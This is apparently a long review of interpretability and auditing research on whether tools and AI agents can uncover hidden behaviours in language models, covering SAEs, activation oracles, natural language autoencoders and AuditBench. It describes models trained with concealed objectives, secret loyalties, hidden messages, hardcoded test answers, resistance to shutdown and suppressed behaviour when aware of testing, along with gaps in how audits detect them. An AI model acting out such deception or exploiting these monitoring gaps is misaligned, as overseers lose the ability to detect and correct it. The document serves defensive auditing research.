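SAEs have done poorly in several direct comparisons with simpler methods, including Google DeepMind's tests of classifiers on unfamiliar data. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these comparisons tested the wrong use. In the failures it reviews, researchers named a concept in advance and asked the SAE to detect it or make a model express it. Across 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. This is unsurprising, because an SAE reconstructs the activations and a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. Prompting a model also worked better than using SAEs to make it talk about a chosen subject.

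SAEs succeeded at tasks where the goal was to find unknown concepts. Researchers used them to find out which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. Probes and prompts cannot easily do this, because someone has to tell them what to look for. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may improve at tasks where the concept is known in advance, and that some newer results on those tasks are positive.

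An agent can use this distinction to choose a tool for the operator's question. To find out whether a model is lying about a test result, the agent should train a probe on good examples or question the model, and need not look for a "lying" feature. Comparing all the features before and after is a reasonable start if the operator wants to know what changes inside the model when it begins to cut corners.

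"Unknown" in this argument means that the researcher cannot name the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. For example, an analyst may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. The SAE still needs a feature for surprise to reveal that link. Combined with the frequency rule, this makes an SAE good at discovering unexpected roles for common concepts, but much less dependable for the rare concepts an auditor may worry about most.

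### Tools that answer in sentences

Some newer tools describe an activation in words without needing a list of learned features. Two of them, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, did not help agents predict the effects of CHIVE's prompt edits. Their descriptions might still alert an agent to something it would not have thought to investigate.

#### Activation oracles

Researchers train an activation oracle, the question-answering tool from the CHIVE test, on conversations they already know some fact about. For instance, they may know that an instruction told the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. They insert an activation from the conversation into the oracle's input, ask a question about that fact, and train the oracle to give the known answer. Users can then ask their own questions.

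Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", although they used natural language autoencoders for their own measurements of such awareness. When they tested the oracles they had trained, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to about 10%. One oracle also gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks. The researchers used a simple training recipe and expect that better ones would reduce these problems.

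An oracle may also build a plausible answer from the question itself. If an agent asks whether the target suspects it is being tested, the oracle may say yes because the question suggests that answer. An agent that relies on oracles also learns only about what it asks. Oracles have to be trained on questions whose answers researchers could establish in advance, which again favours subjects like language and topic over hidden intentions.

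#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tool needs no question. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

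$$\|h - \text{reconstruction}\|^2$$

small on average. The verbalizer does well if its text contains what the reconstructor needs, and nobody has to supply a correct description.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

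The training loss is again an average over mostly ordinary text, so common content keeps some advantage. But a description can combine any words, so a rare concept doesn't need its own feature. One model studied had been trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it. The descriptions sometimes named the fictional study that taught the model about those biases, even though the study was not in the autoencoder's training text. An SAE trained on similarly general text had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The choice of layer still mattered, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer also missed the connecting idea.

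To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, the researchers had another model check the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations.

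Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they rewrote. Strengthening or weakening the model's internal representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to awareness of being tested, though the percentages don't measure how strongly the model held that belief.

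The sampling can miss a lot. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens came from responses of several thousand. If a suspicion is readable on only 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including one of those tokens. Reading every token takes a lot of compute, since each description runs to about 500 tokens, and becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. So someone has to choose which parts to read, and an agent that reads only the passages that already look suspicious will bring back the streetlight effect.

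The descriptions are also partly invented. One named a specific historical source when the text was only about Korean records in general. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An agent could easily waste time investigating a fluent but false detail, so it should confirm any lead with a different method.

Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about in a text. They acknowledge that this also builds in unknown biases. Activity that no such summary would mention may be hard for the verbalizer to express. Researchers can detect some hidden triggers in a model's activations that the model may be unable to describe, and it is uncertain whether the autoencoder would reveal them.

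### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that produces single words instead of sentences. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

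$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the tokens with the highest scores. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to output, not just what it is about to output in one context.

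When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

In safety evaluations, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model had not said it suspected a test. Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This is more useful to an auditor than a description alone, because it suggests that the suspicion was holding the behaviour back. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model and reported the results in an invited commentary that Anthropic published.

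The lens does have a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Concepts don't compete for places on it as they do for an SAE's features, but the basic version has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. A plan to let a test fail quietly would appear as fragments such as "secretly" or "fail", which an agent would have to piece together. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which drops groups of activations that distort the average and filters out words that seem spurious. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though the filter could occasionally remove a word that seems out of place but is correct.

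A larger limit is that the lens reads only part of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that most features lie outside that part. When they suppressed the part it reads, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens is therefore best suited to deliberate thought, such as a suspicion or a plan. If a harmful habit runs automatically, as the wrong answers under harm pressure seemed to, the lens might show no word that reveals it.

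An agent that uses any of these tools to choose what to study will tend to choose whatever the tools describe most clearly. Its log should therefore also record cases where the target model's behaviour changed but the tools returned nothing intelligible, and the operator should reserve part of the budget for investigating some of these cases by other means.

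## Whether AI agents prefer familiar research directions

Nobody seems to have published a study that lets interpretability agents choose their own topics and counts what they choose. Barez and colleagues describe these agents as selecting and applying analysis tools, which is a choice of method rather than topic. The evidence on topics is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from agents that propose or carry out other kinds of research.

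That evidence does not distinguish between a preference for familiar directions, which are close to published work, and a preference for easy ones, where the agent can expect a quick result. Only a preference for easy directions is the streetlight effect. Although some familiar problems are very hard and some new ones are easy, familiar directions are often easy because earlier work leaves behind data, tools and sometimes an answer that the model can recite, as Claude could with a published circuit.

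### Choosing directions within an interpretability question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It used Station, an environment where six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. In one task, the agents received a trained game-playing network and had to find out whether it forms internal plans while solving a box-pushing puzzle. The question came from a published paper, whose 11 main findings the researchers withheld from the agents.

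Du and Chung worried that agents would pursue easy questions and then justify them as important, so they added two safeguards. A supervisor agent held the others to their proposed directions for a fixed period. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to assess its own work, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher. With both safeguards, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. Without them, the agents rediscovered 57.9%. They missed many of the findings that required them to alter the network's plans and watch its moves change, and tended to keep probing for more concepts instead.

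Probing is usually easier than intervening, so this result fits the streetlight effect. It could also mean the agents were less able to intervene successfully. The researchers ran each version three times. They removed both safeguards together, so we can't tell which safeguard mattered.

Another task was to study how recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store and forget information. The agents often worked on improving the networks' memory scores and paid less attention to explaining how the networks forget. They recovered only 41.9% of the original paper's findings. Du and Chung point out that a memory score gives an agent clear feedback on its progress, which an explanation does not.

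The planning paper also reports one author's ratings of 24 of the agents' proposals on a scale from 1 to 5. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 and commented that they dwelt on minor details. These ratings probably make the agents' choices look worse than they were, because the 24 excluded proposals that overlapped with the paper's findings, and human researchers had already found those directions worth pursuing.

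### How far ideas move from the literature

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied familiarity on a much larger scale. They took 155 research areas in 12 fields, gave agents five related papers from an area, and asked for a new research idea. Four of the five agent designs could also search for more papers. Across five language models, the agents produced 219,655 usable ideas.

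The researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. They measured the breadth of $n$ ideas in an area as the average distance between pairs:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of idea $i$, and the distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way. Breadth averaged 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers from the same areas. The agents' ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics the exception.

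Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea moved from its starting papers:

$$\text{distance} = 1-\cos(e,\bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average embedding of the five papers. The agents' ideas averaged 0.322. Later human papers that cited at least one of the five averaged 0.410. This gap appeared in all 12 fields, including mathematics.

Asking for originality did not reliably widen the search. In one design, Agent Laboratory, agents are asked for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were the furthest of any design's from the starting papers (0.382) but also the most alike (breadth 0.541), so the agents apparently moved away from those papers in similar directions. Even when ideas came from different language models, they were closer together (0.570) than the human papers were.

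These gaps don't prove that agents prefer the familiar, because the set-up could have produced part of them. Each idea had to draw on five papers, and blending papers brings ideas closer together. If the five papers are no more alike than any others in their area, ideas that were exact averages of their papers would be roughly 0.23 apart, compared with 0.6 for the papers themselves. Real ideas are not exact averages, but a little blending could easily explain a gap of 0.045.

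The distance comparison has a similar weakness. A human paper counted as later work if it cited even one of the five papers, perhaps in passing, whereas the agents started from all five. We would therefore expect the human papers to be further from the five papers even if people and agents were equally adventurous.

Nobody carried out the agents' ideas, either, whereas human papers describe finished projects, which may have changed direction when an experiment failed or produced a surprise. An agent that only has to write down an idea also saves little effort by choosing an easy one. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that agents stay near the literature they are given, but little evidence about whether agents avoid hard work.

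### Narrow topics or narrow approaches?

An agent can be unoriginal in the problem it chooses or in how it tackles it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. The study gave agents literature published up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research with papers that people published in 2026.

The study labelled every human paper and every agent proposal in one area, automated research, by its task and method. The agents all ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

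| Source | Distinct tasks | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 |
| Agents with no assigned topic | 36 | 103 |
| Agents shown the area's most common topics | 39 | 114 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 |
| Agents with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 220 |

When the agents chose their own topics, they covered fewer than a fifth as many tasks as people did. Showing them which topics were already crowded hardly helped, but assigning topics helped a lot. Agents without an assigned topic wrote their proposals independently, so each choice could have been sensible even though the set was repetitive. An operator who runs the same agent fifty times without assigning topics may keep getting the same few subjects.

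Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents' main weakness is in the approaches they propose. Agents with assigned topics covered most of the human tasks and methods, but their proposals seldom matched the specific approaches in human papers. Their conclusion is about agents that already have a topic. For agents that must find their own, the narrow choice of topics shown in the table is also a serious problem.

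Assigned topics also depend on where the list comes from. The researchers assigned them roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in past papers, with extra weight on recent years. An interpretability team that did the same would spread its agents across the topics in the existing literature, but would assign few to deception, which that literature neglects.

The study also offers a reason to tolerate some familiarity, because the agents' less familiar proposals tended to be weaker. Eleven experienced reviewers rated proposals and human papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points below the papers they resembled, while proposals that resembled no human paper scored 26 points below comparable papers. The reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so prejudice against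 AI may have affected some scores.

### What happens once the work begins

An agent may choose an ambitious target and then abandon it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in "shadow evaluations" run by the CRUX project. The agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for Anthropic's models, and a separate budget for computing hardware.

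The two agents, both built on Claude Opus 4.8, understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had rejected their early hypotheses using small datasets they had invented or selected by hand. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

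The agents had received automated reviews that identified many of the same problems, but they usually added caveats and continued in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

This is closer to the streetlight effect than anything in Tang and Yang's study, because the agents gave up difficult aims on weak evidence while they still had plenty of time and money. It may reflect poor judgement about what counts as a proper test more than a preference for easy work. There were also only two projects, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both models now have successors. Even so, an operator should check what an agent is working on after ten hours as well as what it proposed at the start, because an agent might start by studying deception, get a poor result from thirty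 invented examples, and spend the rest of its budget on something simpler.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks and roughly 100 experiments as it tried to improve an image-recognition network. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even though its instructions permitted another bold attempt. Near the end, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on its current design.

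The researchers attribute most of this caution to the rule for judging experiments. The agent kept a change only if it immediately improved the score, so it couldn't accept a temporary loss on the way to a better result. An interpretability agent that keeps only hypotheses that immediately improve its explanation score would be pushed toward the same caution.

The agent also ignored several directions listed in its original instructions, including training a small network to imitate a larger one. When the researchers later required bold structural ideas and gave five examples, the agent tried versions of all five. This suggests that a firm requirement works better than a list of suggestions, although a single run with several changes at once cannot establish it.

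### How instructions and available data shape the choice

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) recorded what agents chose to study over 13 trial runs as their instructions changed. In the first run, the instructions gave no research field and no procedure for choosing. The agent listed two candidates, picked an exact calculation for a classic probability puzzle, and finished in about 12 minutes, with a limit of three hours.

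Fujimura then set the field to computer science. In one of these runs, 7 of the 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. These topics resembled the limits that the instructions placed on the run, so the agent seemed to have taken them from its own working conditions. In the next version, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could help with, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about society. Other parts of the instructions changed too, but the size of the shift suggests that a narrow choice of topics is not a fixed trait of the model.

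In the final version, the range of topics narrowed again when the agents chose among their candidate questions. Over five runs, they wrote 77 candidates in nine fields, including health, transport and cultural heritage. Two of the five they chose were about wetlands, and the others were about tree cover, temperature forecasts and crops. Four of the five used open data consisting of numerical summaries of satellite images.

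The agents were supposed to choose questions by importance, novelty and similar qualities. Ease did not count towards a question's score, although a very impractical question had to be narrowed first. But earlier checks ruled out questions that lacked usable technology or public data to test the answer against. In one run, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about detecting faint bird calls, because it could not get the model it needed.

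Ease therefore still affected the decision, even though it was left out of the final score. In interpretability, requiring labelled examples and a checkable answer could rule out deception before anyone compared its importance with that of an easier target such as Spanish. An operator can detect this by recording why each target was rejected and counting the important ones rejected only for lack of data.

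### Evidence against a general preference for the familiar

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents performed about equally well whether they started from an experienced safety researcher's idea or chose their own approach. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invented ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small models, and the comparison covered 30 runs of each kind. The result suggests that the agents were not badly limited by their own ideas.

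The human ideas were also no more original than the agents'. A language model rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and that of the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42. When the researchers accepted only methods that a judge considered novel, the agents' scores rose to 64 and 66. In open-ended tests, the more novel method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

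Agents did converge on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. But on some other problems, they switched to a different kind of training when it worked better. A wider variety of ideas was also not associated with better results. There is little reason to object to a familiar method when a reliable score shows that it works.

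These results are about which methods the agents chose, because people had already chosen the problems. They picked ten widely studied failures, including deception, for which public benchmarks existed. They used a benchmark only if the target model initially scored between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A model that misbehaved once in a thousand tests would score 0.999, so its failure would not qualify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents of this kind have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark.

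Anthropic had seen agents duplicate one another's work before. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier study in which each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point to prevent near-identical ideas. One starting point was to use interpretability tools.

Training can also widen a model's range. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained small Qwen3 models to write research proposals. At each step, the model chose an action, such as searching the literature or challenging an assumption, and how adventurous to be. A search could stay close to the topic or go to a distant field. The researchers rewarded the final proposal with

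$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}(R_P + R_F + R_R),$$

where the three scores measure distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance to the problem.

The trained model covered a 27.8% wider range of research directions than the original model. Making the original's output more random did not have the same benefit. This is good evidence that developers can change the preference for familiar directions, though the study compared the trained model only with the original, not with people. The researchers also gave the model each problem, using the title of a real research grant, so it learned to explore a problem more widely but not to decide which problems matter. Algorithms that reward novelty directly have the same limitation, because a new direction may still be unimportant.

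Familiar sources can also lead to useful work. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a researcher asking Claude to improve sparse autoencoders. The two ideas that most impressed the researcher came from Claude, which had adapted them from papers it found online. One was a tilted loss like the one that helps capture rare concepts, though here it improved results only very slightly.

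### How to test an interpretability agent directly

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) provides most of a method for testing whether AI agents prefer familiar research directions. The researchers showed eight models a project's goal and results, followed by two possible next steps, one from the project's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if it stayed the same.

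The models consistently agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs and consistently chose the alternative on 15.0% to 36.2%. In some of these disagreements, the models chose options that scaled up a method or tested whether it generalised. But the researchers did not adjust for how often such options were available, so this may not be a real preference.

The results do not suggest that models simply chose whatever most resembled the current project. The authors' suggestion was the more similar option in 80% of all pairs, and in 77% of the cases where a model consistently rejected it. Similarity therefore seems to have had little influence on these disagreements.

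An operator could show an agent pairs of equally important interpretability targets, one easy and one hard, presented in the same way. If the agent made 40 consistent choices and picked the easier target in 28, that would be fairly strong evidence of a preference, since an agent with no preference would have less than a 1% chance of picking the easier target at least 28 times. Some pairs should set an easy but unfamiliar target against a hard but familiar one, to show whether the agent prefers easy targets or familiar ones.

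The operator should then let the agent investigate some of the targets it chose. The CRUX agents would probably have done well on a test that asked only for a plan, because their first proposals resembled the human authors' proposals. A fair test therefore has to record which target the agent is still investigating after its first few experiments fail.

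## Testing an agent on behaviours planted in advance

An experiment with paired targets can show what an agent prefers to study, but not what it overlooks. To measure what an agent overlooks, researchers need to know what is in the target model before the agent starts, so they train a behaviour into it (a planted behaviour). They then ask an investigator who hasn't been told what the behaviour is to find it, which they call an auditing game. An agent's detection rate is the share of its runs that correctly identify a behaviour known to be present.

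### From human teams to agents

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game with people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

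The resulting habits looked unrelated. Anthropic mentions that the model put chocolate into recipes, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and was reluctant to recommend seeing a doctor. To win, an auditor had to discover their shared motive, which was to please the reward model. Three of the four human teams succeeded.

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat. A team that knows the answer cannot play again, auditors vary in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with agents, which can play the same game many times from the same starting point.

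Their investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

Another agent built tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A separate agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

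The researchers had developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, so its results there may not be representative. Testing a single target model also provides little evidence about which kinds of behaviour agents tend to miss.

### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of targets. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour comes in four versions, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

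All the models in the main experiments are modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B that respond as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted the behaviour in half of them by training on 3,000 conversation transcripts in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on descriptions of the behaviour instead of examples, using 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it.

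Many of the models then admitted the behaviour too readily to be useful targets. In their post announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on 9%. The researchers therefore provoked confessions, rewrote those replies to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. One method, supervised fine-tuning, combined the rewritten replies with conversations that display the behaviour. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and produced models that were harder to audit.

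The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. By default, it could set the target's system prompt and converse with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall detection rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

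The test is generous because it allows the agent nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty, while an operator who received the same report would have to check all ten. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model with nothing to find.

Anthropic included such models in a test of its auditing methods. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. That test was easier in another way, because the saboteurs were not trained in concealment.

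### What extra tools added

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table compares this with some of the other settings.

| Setting | What the agent could also do | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | See replies from the target after a tool had pushed its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Petri transcripts | Read 50 conversations from earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
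| Scaffolded prefilling | Get many replies whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Get many messages that the target wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Get the target's continuations of many raw texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent receives all the results. When the agent had to write each input itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. The agent already had a useful technique but needed help applying it to enough varied inputs.

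The 58.0% average also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. In document-trained models, scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours when the models had supervised fine-tuning against confession, and 82.6% when they had KTO. Since the average covers all four groups, the detection rate on transcript-trained models must have averaged about 31%. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may simply reproduce similar text when asked to continue a document. Developers are unlikely to have trained an ordinary model on thousands of documents describing its hidden faults.

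The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse on them than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, where they raised the average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on transcript-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on KTO models. White-box tools also did not help agents predict the effects of CHIVE's prompt edits, so two different tests give reason to doubt that adding such tools is enough by itself to improve an agent's findings.

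### How Petri's transcripts moved the agent's attention

In the Petri setting, Sheshadri and colleagues changed the material an agent started with and counted how often it found each behaviour. They ran each of Petri's 106 built-in seed instructions three times on every target. For each target, they kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and the agent could read these as well as chat with the target.

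One planted behaviour, Defer-To-Users, makes a model agree with users who are wrong. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with the transcripts. Another, Animal Welfare, makes a model withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this one in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 of 64 with the transcripts.

These two changes add up to a gain of one run. The overall detection rate fell by 4.6 points, or about 41 runs, so the other twelve behaviours account for all of the net loss. The two averages show that the agent got slightly worse, but not that it had become good at finding different behaviours.

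The logs suggest two reasons for this. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents also used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries hardly ever considered. Petri's built-in seeds mostly give a model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of AuditBench's behaviours.

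The agents here were following the material they had. They were not drifting towards easy targets, since self-preservation is a more serious subject than flattery. Starting an agent with a list of serious risks may therefore make it miss serious problems that aren't on the list. An operator who gives agents the results of earlier audits should also run some agents without them and pool the findings. In this experiment, pooling would have kept most of the success on both Animal Welfare and Defer-To-Users.

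### Why good evidence did not become findings

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers found three reasons for this in the agents' logs.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, a useful tool, the agent never called it. On document-trained models, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. When agents could write the opening words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

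Other tools produced false leads. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these admissions instead of continuing a more productive search. On the easiest group of models, agents scored 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone.

Agents also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. In one planted behaviour, the model responds to unsolvable programming problems with code that hardcodes the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a real solution. A sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which pointed to the right area, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for hardcoded answers. In another case, Petri's summaries described the planted behaviour itself, a model growing increasingly enthusiastic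 during a conversation, but the agents interpreted it as sycophancy.

White-box tools did sometimes lead an agent to the right subject. A model with the Anti-AI Regulation behaviour expresses scepticism about regulation when someone discusses specific AI legislation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. CHIVE's test could not have shown this benefit because its behaviours were preselected.

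The researchers picked this case as an illustration from hundreds of combinations of tool and model. On average, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the scaffolded tools did so in 15. AI regulation is also a common subject in ordinary text, so an autoencoder is more likely to have features for it than for a rarer concept.

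### Are agents missing the dangerous behaviours or the conditional ones?

An agent might miss some behaviours because they are relevant to safety, perhaps since such behaviours are subtle or the agent is reluctant to raise them. It might miss others because it never tries the contexts in which they appear. The results for individual behaviours help to separate these explanations. AuditBench does not rate severity, so the third column below is a rough judgement.

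| Behaviour | When it appears | Severity | Result with chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | In nearly every reply | Low | Reliably found |
| Emotional Bond: tries to make users attached to it | In nearly every reply | High | Reliably found |
| Animal Welfare | When a user might harm animals | Moderate | Found in 60 of 64 runs |
| Defer-To-Users | When a user is wrong | Moderate | Found in 17 of 64 runs |
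| Contextual Optimism: gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | When the user works at Anthropic | Moderate | Rarely found |
| Secret Loyalty: favours Russia's interests | In policy discussions | High | Often never elicited |
| Data Poisoning: hides messages in its outputs | When it believes it is generating synthetic data | High | Often never elicited |
| Anti-AI Regulation | When specific legislation comes up | High | Found in 1 of 16 runs on one version |

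Context explains the results in the table better than severity does. Agents easily found the two behaviours that are nearly always visible but had trouble with most of those that need a particular user or topic. Hardcoded test answers also fit this pattern, since they appear only when a user sets an impossible programming problem. Agents reliably found Emotional Bond despite its severity, and Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to its appearing in nearly every response. They missed the harmless habit of growing more enthusiastic, even when given a description of it.

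Animal Welfare is the exception, a context-dependent behaviour that the agent still found in 94% of runs. The agent may ask about ethics by habit and soon reach animals, or the model may bring up the subject itself. If the first explanation is right, detection depends mainly on whether the agent usually tries the context in which a behaviour appears. An agent that habitually asks about ethics but not legislation would do well on one behaviour and badly on another of similar difficulty.

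The 14 behaviours cannot separate the effect of severity from the effect of having a trigger, because most of the severe ones are also conditional. A better comparison would give mild and severe behaviours the same trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built models like this for another purpose in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They planted five behaviours in versions of Qwen3 8B, ranging from leaving tasks unfinished to arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the model's replies.

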